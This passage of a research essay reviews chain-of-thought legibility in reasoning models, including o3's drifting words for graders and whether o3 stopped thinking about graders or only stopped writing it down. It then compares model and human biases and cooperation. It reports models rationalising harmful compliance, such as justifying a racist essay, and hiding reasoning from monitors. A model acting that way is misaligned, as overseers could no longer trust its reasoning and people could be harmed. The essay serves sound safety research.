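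The R1 score has since come into doubt. Because R1's weights are public, many companies run copies of it, and a badly configured copy can produce random-looking words in its reasoning and its answers alike. When nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, traced the original run, the requests had all gone to one such company, Targon. He repeated the experiment in April 2026 with a different provider and got much less illegible text and much higher accuracy. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

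Jozdien had earlier recalled a different pattern, in which the providers with clean reasoning were the ones that marked their copies as compressed. The rise in accuracy is still strong evidence for nostalgebraist's explanation, since a faulty server would damage both the text and the answers. The re-run does not cover QwQ, and the close scores of R1 and R1-Zero are now weak evidence about whether DeepSeek succeeded in making R1 readable.

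### The vocabulary of o3

In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in joint work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, such as "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Other words the model used often were "overshadow", "vantage", "marinade" and "parted". A problem with an outside provider cannot explain these examples, because they come from research with OpenAI itself.

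The researchers compared how often words appear in o3's reasoning and in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning. At that rate, a word that people use once in ten million words would appear six times in every thousand. The odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests designed to elicit deception, which shows that they are a general feature of the model's reasoning and makes it unlikely that they mainly serve to hide something.

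In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of earlier checkpoints of o3. The checkpoints came from a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. At the start of that period the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". By the end it wrote them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the situation in the prompt. For example, "scoreboard" might first mean the score in a game described in the prompt, and later mean whatever system will grade the model's answer.

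Semantic drift of this kind is easy to miss. Reviewers had to read a great deal by hand to find these words, because a sentence about watchers who might check something looks like ordinary English, while "disclaim disclaim" stands out. A chain of thought can therefore stay legible but become harder to monitor if readers assume familiar words have their usual meanings.

o3 also used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. In the five tests that OpenAI examined most closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, which evaluates advanced models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research. METR took this for a mistake about who was testing the model, but GPT-5 may have been using the name as loosely as o3 did.

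These changes of meaning are close to ones that people make. English speakers call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, and calling examiners "watchers" is a simple metaphor. They are better evidence of a private jargon than of an alien language. Over the same stretch of training, o3 also reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, which would make its words for graders more common even if their meanings had not changed. To tell a change of meaning from a change of subject, researchers would have to choose one thing the model refers to and compare the words it uses for that thing early and late in training.

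### Shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in 2026 that much strange reasoning comes from human text. He gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. He could generate endless puzzles of this kind, so the model was unlikely to have seen any particular one. As the model worked on a puzzle, it began leaving out verbs and the spaces after commas, shortened the names of the animals, and sometimes inserted a Chinese word.

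DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. The model abbreviates words in its chains of thought, but the abbreviations don't save tokens, which suggests that it didn't invent them to escape the length penalty. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. One passage took 92 tokens in the shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The abbreviations are shorter to write by hand, and 1a3orn infers that the model learned them from people's hurried notes.

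The Chinese words support the same conclusion. Most of them, such as 至少 ("at least"), fit the context. Occasionally the model wrote a character that made no sense but sounded the same as one that did. In one example that another writer found, it wrote 到 instead of 道 in the phrase for "don't know". Both are pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. The model doesn't type this way, so it most likely copied the error from text written by people who do.

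The typing errors are good evidence of where the Chinese text came from, though they are rare. The token count comes from one passage and shows only that this shorthand is inefficient. Neither finding shows what happens without countermeasures, because DeepSeek was already rewarding V3.2 for using a consistent language. Still, both weaken the common inference that terse or mixed-language reasoning must be the first stage of a new language.

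1a3orn has a more general reason to doubt that chains of thought will leave human language, which is that people hardly ever invent a language to solve a problem. They add notation to a language they already have, as the inventors of calculus did. English also has plenty of room for denser reasoning, since a good essayist packs far more into a sentence than a reasoning model does. One reply is that people also use language to talk to each other, which keeps the meanings of their words stable, whereas a model can earn its reward without anyone understanding its chain of thought.

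### Six possible causes

In an earlier essay, 1a3orn listed six causes of strange text, which could operate together. He calls one of them a spandrel, a term from biology for a by-product of evolution that had no function of its own. He compares it to the red socks an athlete once won in and now wears to every final. The tests in the last column follow from his descriptions.

| Cause | How the strange text arises | What would support it |
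|---|---|---|
| A better language | Words take on new senses because the model reasons better with them | Strange attempts succeed more often than plain ones |
| Spandrels | Training reinforces an accidental habit along with the good reasoning around it | The model can lose the habit without losing accuracy |
| Context refresh | Filler pushes an unproductive line of thought further back in the text | The model changes its approach after the filler |
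| Deliberate obfuscation | The model tries to hide its reasoning from readers | Strange text is most common where the model has something to hide |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the words in place, so they change at random | Repeated training runs drift in different directions |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Strange text appears where a task calls on both |

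The evidence is clearest against two of these explanations. Jozdien's near-zero correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are developing a better language, at least in QwQ. o3's frequent use of odd words on science questions is evidence against deliberate obfuscation, which 1a3orn also considers unlikely unless developers train on the content of the reasoning.

One o3 transcript is consistent with context refresh, though that explanation may sound too human. The model repeated a few words more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then reassessed its situation. This single passage cannot show that the repetition caused the change of direction. An experiment by nostalgebraist suggests that the loops are useless, or at best very inefficient. He asked o3 to work out the meaning of a phrase made of words it often uses. The model tried ciphers and initial letters, got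 stuck in a loop repeating the same fourteen words fourteen times, and never connected the phrase with its own behaviour. Schoen replies that a model may be able to use words in its reasoning even if it cannot interpret them in a prompt.

Natural drift and spandrels fit the remaining evidence best, and they are difficult to tell apart. In both cases the strange text is no better than plain text, so a developer could remove it with little loss. Both also imply that outcome-based training can lead reasoning away from human text even when the change brings no benefit.

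### Drift as the default or as a fault

Schoen, a co-author of both studies of o3, argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. He does not expect a new language to emerge, and he thinks easy remedies probably exist. He objects to treating each odd model as an isolated mistake, because people only offer that explanation after the fact. He thinks that when a company's model reasons in friendly, polished English, observers should suspect that the company trained the reasoning to look that way.

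According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the exception. He has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, among others, and found none of it nearly as strange as o3's. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. He concludes that the reward hardly constrains legibility at present levels of ability, so legibility depends on the details of training and on the model's state when training began. 1a3orn largely agrees and thinks mid-training in particular determines the style of the reasoning. He regards o3's repetition as a weakness that a better training recipe would remove.

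Both sides have conceded points. 1a3orn first supposed that published examples of o3's reasoning were perhaps one in a thousand, picked for their oddity, but withdrew this after seeing the word counts. Schoen agrees that the finished o3 is an unusually degenerate case and that its endless repetitions probably do nothing.

Those on nostalgebraist's side can fairly complain that Schoen's claim is hard to disprove. Illegible reasoning supports it, and if a model's reasoning is legible, the developer may have taken unseen countermeasures. Schoen's side can fairly reply that "a fault in that particular run" can excuse any illegible model. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to settle either point, so surveys of finished models cannot decide the dispute.

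Studies of training itself are more useful. In DeepSeek's controlled experiment, a model that started out writing readable text mixed languages more and more when trained without a countermeasure. Meta reported that when it trained CWM, an open programming model, gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in training, but could increase later when the algorithm reinforced successful attempts that happened to contain it. Meta saw this increase especially in agentic software engineering.

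Schoen has support from several developers on language mixing and occasional gibberish. But researchers have tracked words changing their meaning across training checkpoints only in o3, so "default" is too strong a term for that change. Calling it a "fault" is too dismissive, though, when nothing in the reward would correct it.

### What the models learned from earlier models

A new model trained on an earlier model's reasoning picks up its style. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions" again, and 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI used o3's reasoning to train them. If he is right, the strange language may have arisen only once, in o3, and passed to the other two models, so the three should not be counted as independent evidence of drift.

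The same caution applies to readable models. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the content of Claude's reasoning before Claude 4.5 and then stopped, although it still fine-tuned the later models on reasoning from the earlier ones. He first took this as support for his view, because if drift were the default, the later models should have become less legible without the direct reward, and they did not.

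It then emerged that, for several recent models, Anthropic had accidentally let the grader see the chain of thought in some training episodes. Schoen takes this as evidence that the legibility came from pressure on the reasoning. But as nostalgebraist points out, the grader had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, so it is unclear how strong the pressure was or in which direction it pushed. Claude's readable reasoning is therefore poor evidence for either side, because no recent Claude model is known to have gone through long outcome-based training with no pressure on its reasoning.

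OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on example chains of thought during safety training, which seems to have made its reasoning more repetitive. Schoen reports that before this training, the model already used "Redwood" and its other special terms but fell into repetitive loops far less often. He believes the fine-tuning produced most of the loops, a result that surprised him. Few chains from before safety training are public, so outsiders can check this only roughly, and nostalgebraist finds even those chains harder to read than other models' reasoning.

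If Schoen is right, the most famous examples of o3's reasoning are weak evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning, because a later stage of training caused their most striking feature. The subtler changes in "watchers" and "scoreboard" are better evidence because they came earlier. The case also shows that fine-tuning on chains of thought does not guarantee legibility, so such training would not by itself explain why some models' reasoning is easy to read.

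Newer models have not steadily returned to plain English. Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, were in a non-Latin script, according to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. That is about 34 times the figure for GPT-5, which was 0.016 per cent. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more frequent where the reasoning had broken down into repetition. Most of this resembles the language mixing in R1-Zero more than the private vocabulary of o3, and a monitor that reads several languages could follow it. Because the two models were trained separately, comparing them cannot show which stage of training caused the difference.

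A return to plain English would not prove that monitoring had become easier. In one test, OpenAI found that o3 wrote far less about graders after safety training, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about them or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

### The comparison that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would need one starting model and several long runs of the same outcome-based training, with checkpoints saved throughout. Nothing in the training should reward or penalise the chain of thought, and no grader should see it. The runs should differ mainly in mid-training, since nostalgebraist and 1a3orn expect reasoning that starts out readable to stay readable.

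| Starting model | Pressure on the reasoning | If drift is the default | If drift is a fault of particular runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text from earlier reasoning models | None | Nearly every run drifts | Some runs drift and others do not |
| Mid-trained on readable reasoning | None | Runs drift, perhaps later | Most runs stay readable |
| Mid-trained on readable reasoning | Length penalty only | Runs drift and become terser | Runs become terser in ways people do |

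The second row matters most, because persistent drift from a readable start would be hard to explain by the model's earlier training. Repeating the run several times would show whether the drift was due to chance. The training would also have to be long, because o3's vocabulary developed over far more training than most academic experiments can manage.

Readers should grade the passages without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Given what happened with R1, all the checkpoints should run on the same software. Counting foreign or rare words would miss "watchers", so the readers should also say what particular words refer to, and the researchers should check those interpretations against the same checkpoint's other uses of the words. To measure monitorability, the researchers would need a separate test in which readers predict the model's next action from its reasoning.

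Olmo 3's RL-Zero models come closest among public models. Their base model's mid-training data already included long reasoning traces, so they could help with the table's second row but not the first. Their training was also short by commercial standards. A developer with o3's intermediate checkpoints could do the tests of word meaning immediately, but the results would cover only one training run.

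## Biases and choices of reasoning models compared with people's

A model can reason in plain English and still make a choice that few people would make. Psychologists and economists have spent decades recording how people misjudge odds, react to irrelevant details and share money with strangers, so researchers can put the same questions to a language model and compare the answers. Most of these studies test finished models, so they provide better evidence of how reasoning models behave than of which stage of training caused that behavior.

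### Six biases on a signed scale

Several of the studies take their questions from a benchmark that Malberg and colleagues published in 2024. Each item describes a management decision in two versions that differ in one detail. To test for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate, one version asks only what level of resources to allocate to some purpose. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent.

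Kraishan applied the signed bias score described earlier to such items. If a model's average answer on a seven-point scale rises from 5.0 to 6.2 after it reads the high number, the score is 1.2 ÷ 6, or +0.20.

He chose 30 items, five for each of six biases, and tested seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Every model answered each version ten times at each thinking setting, which took 12,350 calls in all.

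In all four families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their comparators, which answered without thinking. The average difference was 0.031, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.157; 95 per cent confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The lower end of that interval would mean that thinking reduced bias by only 0.010. The average size of the bias was between 0.24 and 0.30 in the three families with the clearest figures, so any improvement from thinking is likely to be very small.

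Longer thinking did not reduce bias either. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because its reasoning length did change with the requested limit. The size of its bias stayed flat as its thinking increased from none to an average of about 620 tokens, while its signed score moved slightly away from the human direction, by about 0.05.

The direction of the biases was more surprising than their size:

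| Bias | The usual pattern in people | Average score | Reliable across the five items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.139 | No |
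| Escalation of commitment | Past investment makes people persist with a failing plan | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | No |

Every model showed anchoring in the same direction as people. On framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation, every model showed the opposite of the human bias, including the three that do not generate reasoning before they answer. One of those three, Qwen3-Instruct, had the strongest reversal of loss aversion, at −0.87. The reversal is therefore not specific to reasoning models, and this evidence is not enough to attribute it to reinforcement learning. Kraishan suspects that preference tuning caused it, possibly by training models to give answers that sound rational. He points out that Hagendorff and colleagues found that human-like errors weakened or vanished between earlier GPT models and ChatGPT,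 well before reasoning models existed.

The reversals need confirmation because each bias was tested with only five items. Kraishan argues that the choice of items alone would not make all seven models lean the same way, but all seven answered the same five items. If those items were unusual, or the benchmark had recorded their direction wrongly, every model would show the same reversal. Malberg and colleagues found biases in the human direction when they ran the full benchmark on 20 older models.

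Kraishan suggests that someone who cared only about average payoffs would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion items. If so, the two versions differ in something that ought to affect the choice, and zero would not be the rational score for these items.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave judgment items from the same benchmark to three non-reasoning models, and the average answer shifted by −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points. They define the shift as the change from the control version to the treatment version. Because some human biases lower an answer and others raise it, a negative average need not mean movement against the human pattern, so these results are not clear support for Kraishan.

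Kraishan's results are compatible with both views of reinforcement learning. Anchoring survived in every reasoning model, which fits the view that emphasizes pretraining. It also fits the opposing view, because outcome-based training does not penalize a model for letting an irrelevant number influence a budget.

### Fewer biased answers from some reasoning models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result for reasoning models in a much larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*. They collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to scenarios about eight biases. Their resistance score is one minus the share of biased answers, so it cannot detect reversals.

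One of their scenarios offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 per cent of the time, so choosing the second counts as a framing error. A model that always discounted positively worded statistics would score perfectly here, although it would be just as sensitive to wording as a person. High resistance to framing on this measure is therefore compatible with Kraishan's negative framing scores.

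Knipper and colleagues write that training for reasoning improved resistance to framing and brought no comparable gain elsewhere. Their own figures suggest a broader gain. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored higher than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases:

| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.602 | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| Representativeness | 0.401 | 0.587 | 0.515 |
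| Interpretation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.814 |
| Prospect theory | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Confirmation | 0.922 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Anchoring | 0.723 | 0.776 | 0.728 |
| Overattribution | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.687 |
| Availability | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.944 |

Representativeness means judging people or events by how well they fit a stereotype. Interpretation bias means reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous situation, and overattribution means explaining behaviour by character when circumstances might explain it. The prospect theory items test whether a model turns down a favourable gamble to avoid a possible loss.

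The distilled model, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored above Qwen2.5-32B on seven of the eight biases. Imitating worked reasoning can therefore bring most of the improvement without any reinforcement learning on the model itself. But a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.738, almost the same as the 0.740 of Llama-3.3-70B.

When a question has a right answer, giving fewer biased answers is also weak evidence of how human-like a model is. In one prospect theory item, a player can take 100 coins or accept a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average. A model that works this out will choose the gamble, and people who work it out often do too.

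### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem better by sorting every answer as rational, human-like or neither. It also separates questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, from questions about preferences, such as how much risk to take. The separation matters because preferring safety is not a miscalculation in the way that a wrong probability can be, although preferences can still be inconsistent.

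One of their questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. Participants receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Most take the certain $500. Then they imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most now take the gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who chooses by final wealth would answer both the same way.

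Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 3 Opus matched the human majority on four of six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Telling the models to think like a rational investor made their answers somewhat more rational on both kinds of question.

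None of these is a reasoning model, so the results cannot show what outcome-based reinforcement learning does, but they suggest examining beliefs and preferences separately. There is a direct reason to expect training that rewards correct answers to improve beliefs, but no obvious reason to expect it to change a harmless preference. A reasoning model could therefore stop making human mistakes about probability and keep a human dislike of risk. Bini and colleagues guess that human feedback made the preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power improved the beliefs, but they tested neither idea.

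The familiar wording of these questions may also have affected the answers. The models' training text probably included Kahneman and Tversky's examples along with reports of what most people chose. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models imitate human choices in their training text even when the text labels those choices as biased, so training on a psychology paper that warns against an error could lead a model to make it. A human-like answer to a famous question may therefore reflect knowledge of the literature more than a general tendency to choose as people do. This could help explain why the older models showed human preferences on classic questions while Kraishan's newer ones tended toward the opposite preferences on management scenarios, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

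### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated where models' biases come from by swapping the fine-tuning data of two base models. OLMo-7B's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Google's T5-11B had a version fine-tuned on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on both collections and repeated every combination with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

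They then scored each of the twelve fine-tuned models on 32 biases. Models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar scores if the fine-tuning data determined the biases, while models with the same base should have similar scores if pretraining did.

Grouping by base model worked better. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

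| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The order is clear, but all the scores are close to zero, so even models with the same base differed a good deal from one another. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same order. This is useful support because the main experiment relied on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and on a much reduced copy of Flan.

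Fine-tuning still had large effects. One of the biases is people's tendency to accept a valid argument more readily if its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on this measure and T5 scored −0.03. The developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and +0.50, respectively. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones. The base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, although hardly any bias was visible before fine-tuning.

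The experiment shows that two models can still make different choices after later training on the same examples. It does not trace any bias to particular human writing, because "pretraining" here covers differences between OLMo and T5 in architecture and size as well as in training text.

Itzhak and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and there are reasons both to expect and to doubt that their result extends to it. *RL's Razor* suggests that reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, which would leave the base model's influence in place. But a developer can run reinforcement learning for much longer, with the same reward pushing every update in the same direction, and this could weaken that influence. Repeating the swap with two base models and two sets of rewarded problems would test this directly. The biases would be similar among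 models trained on the same problems if they came from the reward, and among models with the same base if they came from pretraining.

### Cooperation in economic games

Reasoning models have differed from other models more in choices that affect other people than in the standard biases. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used several games in which players must give something up to help others.

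In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, and each player either keeps the points or puts them all in a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, whatever the others do. A player who keeps the points while the other three contribute ends with 250.

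Their prisoner's dilemma has two players, who can each keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In a third game, the dictator game, the model simply decides how much of 100 points to give away. Each model played each game 100 times:

| Models (non-reasoning, then reasoning) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average gift in the dictator game |
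|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41, 32 |

Cooperation falls sharply in the OpenAI and Google pairs, but another experiment shows that such a fall need not come from reinforcement learning. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before it chose. Its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent with no reasoning steps to 33 per cent with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on an initial answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so writing more text was enough to change its choices.

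The content of the extra reasoning probably matters more than its length. In one example, GPT-4o's steps included weighing the uncertainty and ensuring its self-interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote extra reasoning, but it contributed almost as often as it did without it. Reasoning lowers cooperation when it leads to the argument that a player always ends up with more by keeping the points, and models differ in how often they act on it.

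DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without thinking, so the gap between it and R1 looks small. Learning from an R1-series model could also have lowered V3's cooperation, but the games alone cannot show whether it did.

The results also do not establish that the reasoning models are less like people. Li and Shirado compared models only with each other, so their figures do not show whether a contribution rate of 96 per cent or 20 per cent is closer to what people would do with these instructions. Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster were more likely to contribute, and concluded that reflection can suppress a cooperative impulse. Li and Shirado draw a parallel between this pattern and their models' behaviour. Other psychologists dispute Rand, Greene and Nowak's interpretation, but if it is right, a model that becomes less generous after thinking has reproduced a human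 pattern.

Li and Shirado suggest that developers made GPT-4o generous by using human feedback to reward helpful, prosocial answers, so its generosity may not come from human text either. Testing a base model would show whether later training had raised cooperation before reasoning lowered it again. If it had, a reasoning model that cooperates less than a chat model could be closer to the human text prior.

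In repeated play, the models also responded to each other. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept contributing over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players contributed only about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started by contributing about 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, until the group's overall rate settled below 50 per cent.

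### A repeated game with a human benchmark

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006, so their results allow a more direct comparison. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds and receive 20 tokens in each. A player's payoff before any rewards or punishments is

payoff = 20 − own contribution + (1.6 × total contributions ÷ number of players in the group).

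In a group of seven, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. At the start of every round, players choose between two groups. One lets its members reward and punish each other, and gives each member another 20 tokens for this purpose. Each token spent adds one token to another player's payoff or takes three away. If everybody joins this group and contributes everything, each player can earn 52 tokens in a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

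| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | almost none in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
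| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model and was further from the human average. The study's title reflects this result, but two other patterns in the figures complicate it.

The o3-mini model contributed more at higher reasoning effort. If thinking itself made models selfish, it should have contributed least at the high setting. The high-effort figure could be due to chance because it comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. Still, this is the only comparison in this experiment that varies the amount of thinking within one model, and it is evidence against the headline finding.

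The reasoning models also enforced cooperation more like people did. People punished more often than they rewarded. Every model preferred rewards, but three of the five reasoning settings used punishment relatively more than any non-reasoning model did. Llama's contributions matched people's almost exactly, although it hardly punished anyone.

Explanations from o1-mini were openly self-interested. In a group without sanctions, it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". People's contributions also tend to start high and decline in repeated games without punishment, so the human players succeeded partly because they moved to the group that allowed punishment. About 93 per cent had joined that group by the final rounds, while the o1-mini players chose it only 28 per cent of the time overall. Much of the difference between o1-mini and people may therefore come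 from which group they joined rather than how they behaved once there.

The argument that o1-mini gave could appear in a game theory textbook. Human text contains both ordinary people's generosity and economists' proofs that contributing does not pay. A model that treats the game as an economics exam question has moved away from the typical player, but it may not have moved away from human writing. Training on problems with a single correct answer could plausibly encourage a model to read questions that way. Testing this would require running the same game before and after such training, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models from different developers and generations. They found that Llama and o1-mini each behaved much the same when the game's settings changed or it was presented as a story, so the contrast between those two models does not depend on the exact wording.

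### Models as substitutes for participants

Social scientists want to use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. This use is a demanding test of how humanlike a model is, because a good stand-in has to change its answers when people would.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. The experiments concerned motivated reasoning, in which a person works towards a conclusion they already want and gives more weight to evidence that supports it. In one of the original experiments, participants read about an American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation gave opinions closer to their party's position.

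The researchers tested ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five developers. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' average opinion in each experimental condition with people's. Tau is 1 if two rankings of the conditions are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. No model closely reproduced the human results. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy experiment, and most were below 0.3.

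The reasoning models were not clearly worse. In eight cases, both models from one developer gave enough usable answers to the same experiment. The non-reasoning model had the higher correlation in five and the reasoning model in three. The three correlations that were both positive and statistically significant all came from non-reasoning models. This is weak evidence that reasoning models do worse, as expected, but many results are missing. The reasoning models failed to give enough usable answers in 11 of 20 cases, compared with 7 of 20 for the others. This difference may matter more in practice, because a model that declines to state an opinion is a poor substitute for a person who has one.

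The failure may be partly due to the main test giving the models no political identity, since a reminder of party loyalty can only influence someone who has a party. Where the original results differed by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left. In one experiment they also gave some of the models demographic details, and they say this supported their main conclusion.

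### What the comparisons leave open

These results rest on different comparisons, and few of them can isolate reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Results that rest on it |
|---|---|
| More or less thinking in one model | Kraishan on Claude and GPT-5.1; Li and Shirado on GPT-4o with written steps and on Claude; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on o3-mini's effort settings |
| A reasoning model against a related model | Kraishan on DeepSeek and Qwen; Knipper and colleagues on QwQ; Li and Shirado on o1, Gemini and R1; Pate and colleagues |
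| Reasoning models against unmatched models | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on contributions |
| Non-reasoning models only | Bini and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped fine-tuning data |

Experiments within a single model give the best evidence about the effects of thinking, and their results are mixed. Writing out reasoning made GPT-4o much less cooperative, but it barely affected Claude's cooperation and didn't change the size of Claude's biases. The largest gaps, such as those between GPT-4o and o1, come from comparisons between sibling models, which have the confounds described earlier.

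None of the results in the table compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) does make that comparison, again for motivated reasoning.

### Rationalising that came from a reward

Howe and Carroll trained five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to write their reasoning before answering. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests. The other four gave advice on simple choices and were rewarded for different preferences, one for risky options, one for safe options, one for immediate payoffs and one for delayed payoffs. In each of ten rounds, every copy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

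The researchers then gave each copy a set of written principles that contradicted its training. For example, the copy rewarded for safe choices received principles that favoured taking risks. After each round, they recorded whether the copy followed the principles. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the copy's reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently graded 50 passages, and 46 of those grades were within one point of Gemini's.

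As training went on, all five copies followed the principles less and rationalised more, misreading the principles or downplaying inconvenient ones. In one chain of thought, the model justified writing a racist essay by claiming that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

The reward determined which conclusions these excuses defended. In opposite training runs, copies of the same starting model learned to defend caution or risk, and immediate or delayed payoffs, depending on what the researchers had rewarded. The kinds of excuse probably came from pretraining, since the starting model already wrote fluent arguments for many positions. People rationalise in much the same way, so anyone who saw only the final model might think the whole habit was learned from them.

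The experiment is limited evidence about commercial reasoning models because it used one small model and fewer than 240 training prompts per task, and it rewarded a tendency rather than a correct solution. The main test prompt may also have encouraged rationalising, because in the advice tasks the model had to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily.

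Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a human-looking pattern in a reasoning model survived from pretraining, since reinforcement learning can also produce one. A defender of the persona selection model could say that training had selected a character who makes excuses, and that may be a fair description. But the same character would fit both the model that argues for caution and the one that argues for risk. To predict which side a copy would take, an observer would need to know what its training had rewarded.

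## Whether the model still behaves like a character learned from text

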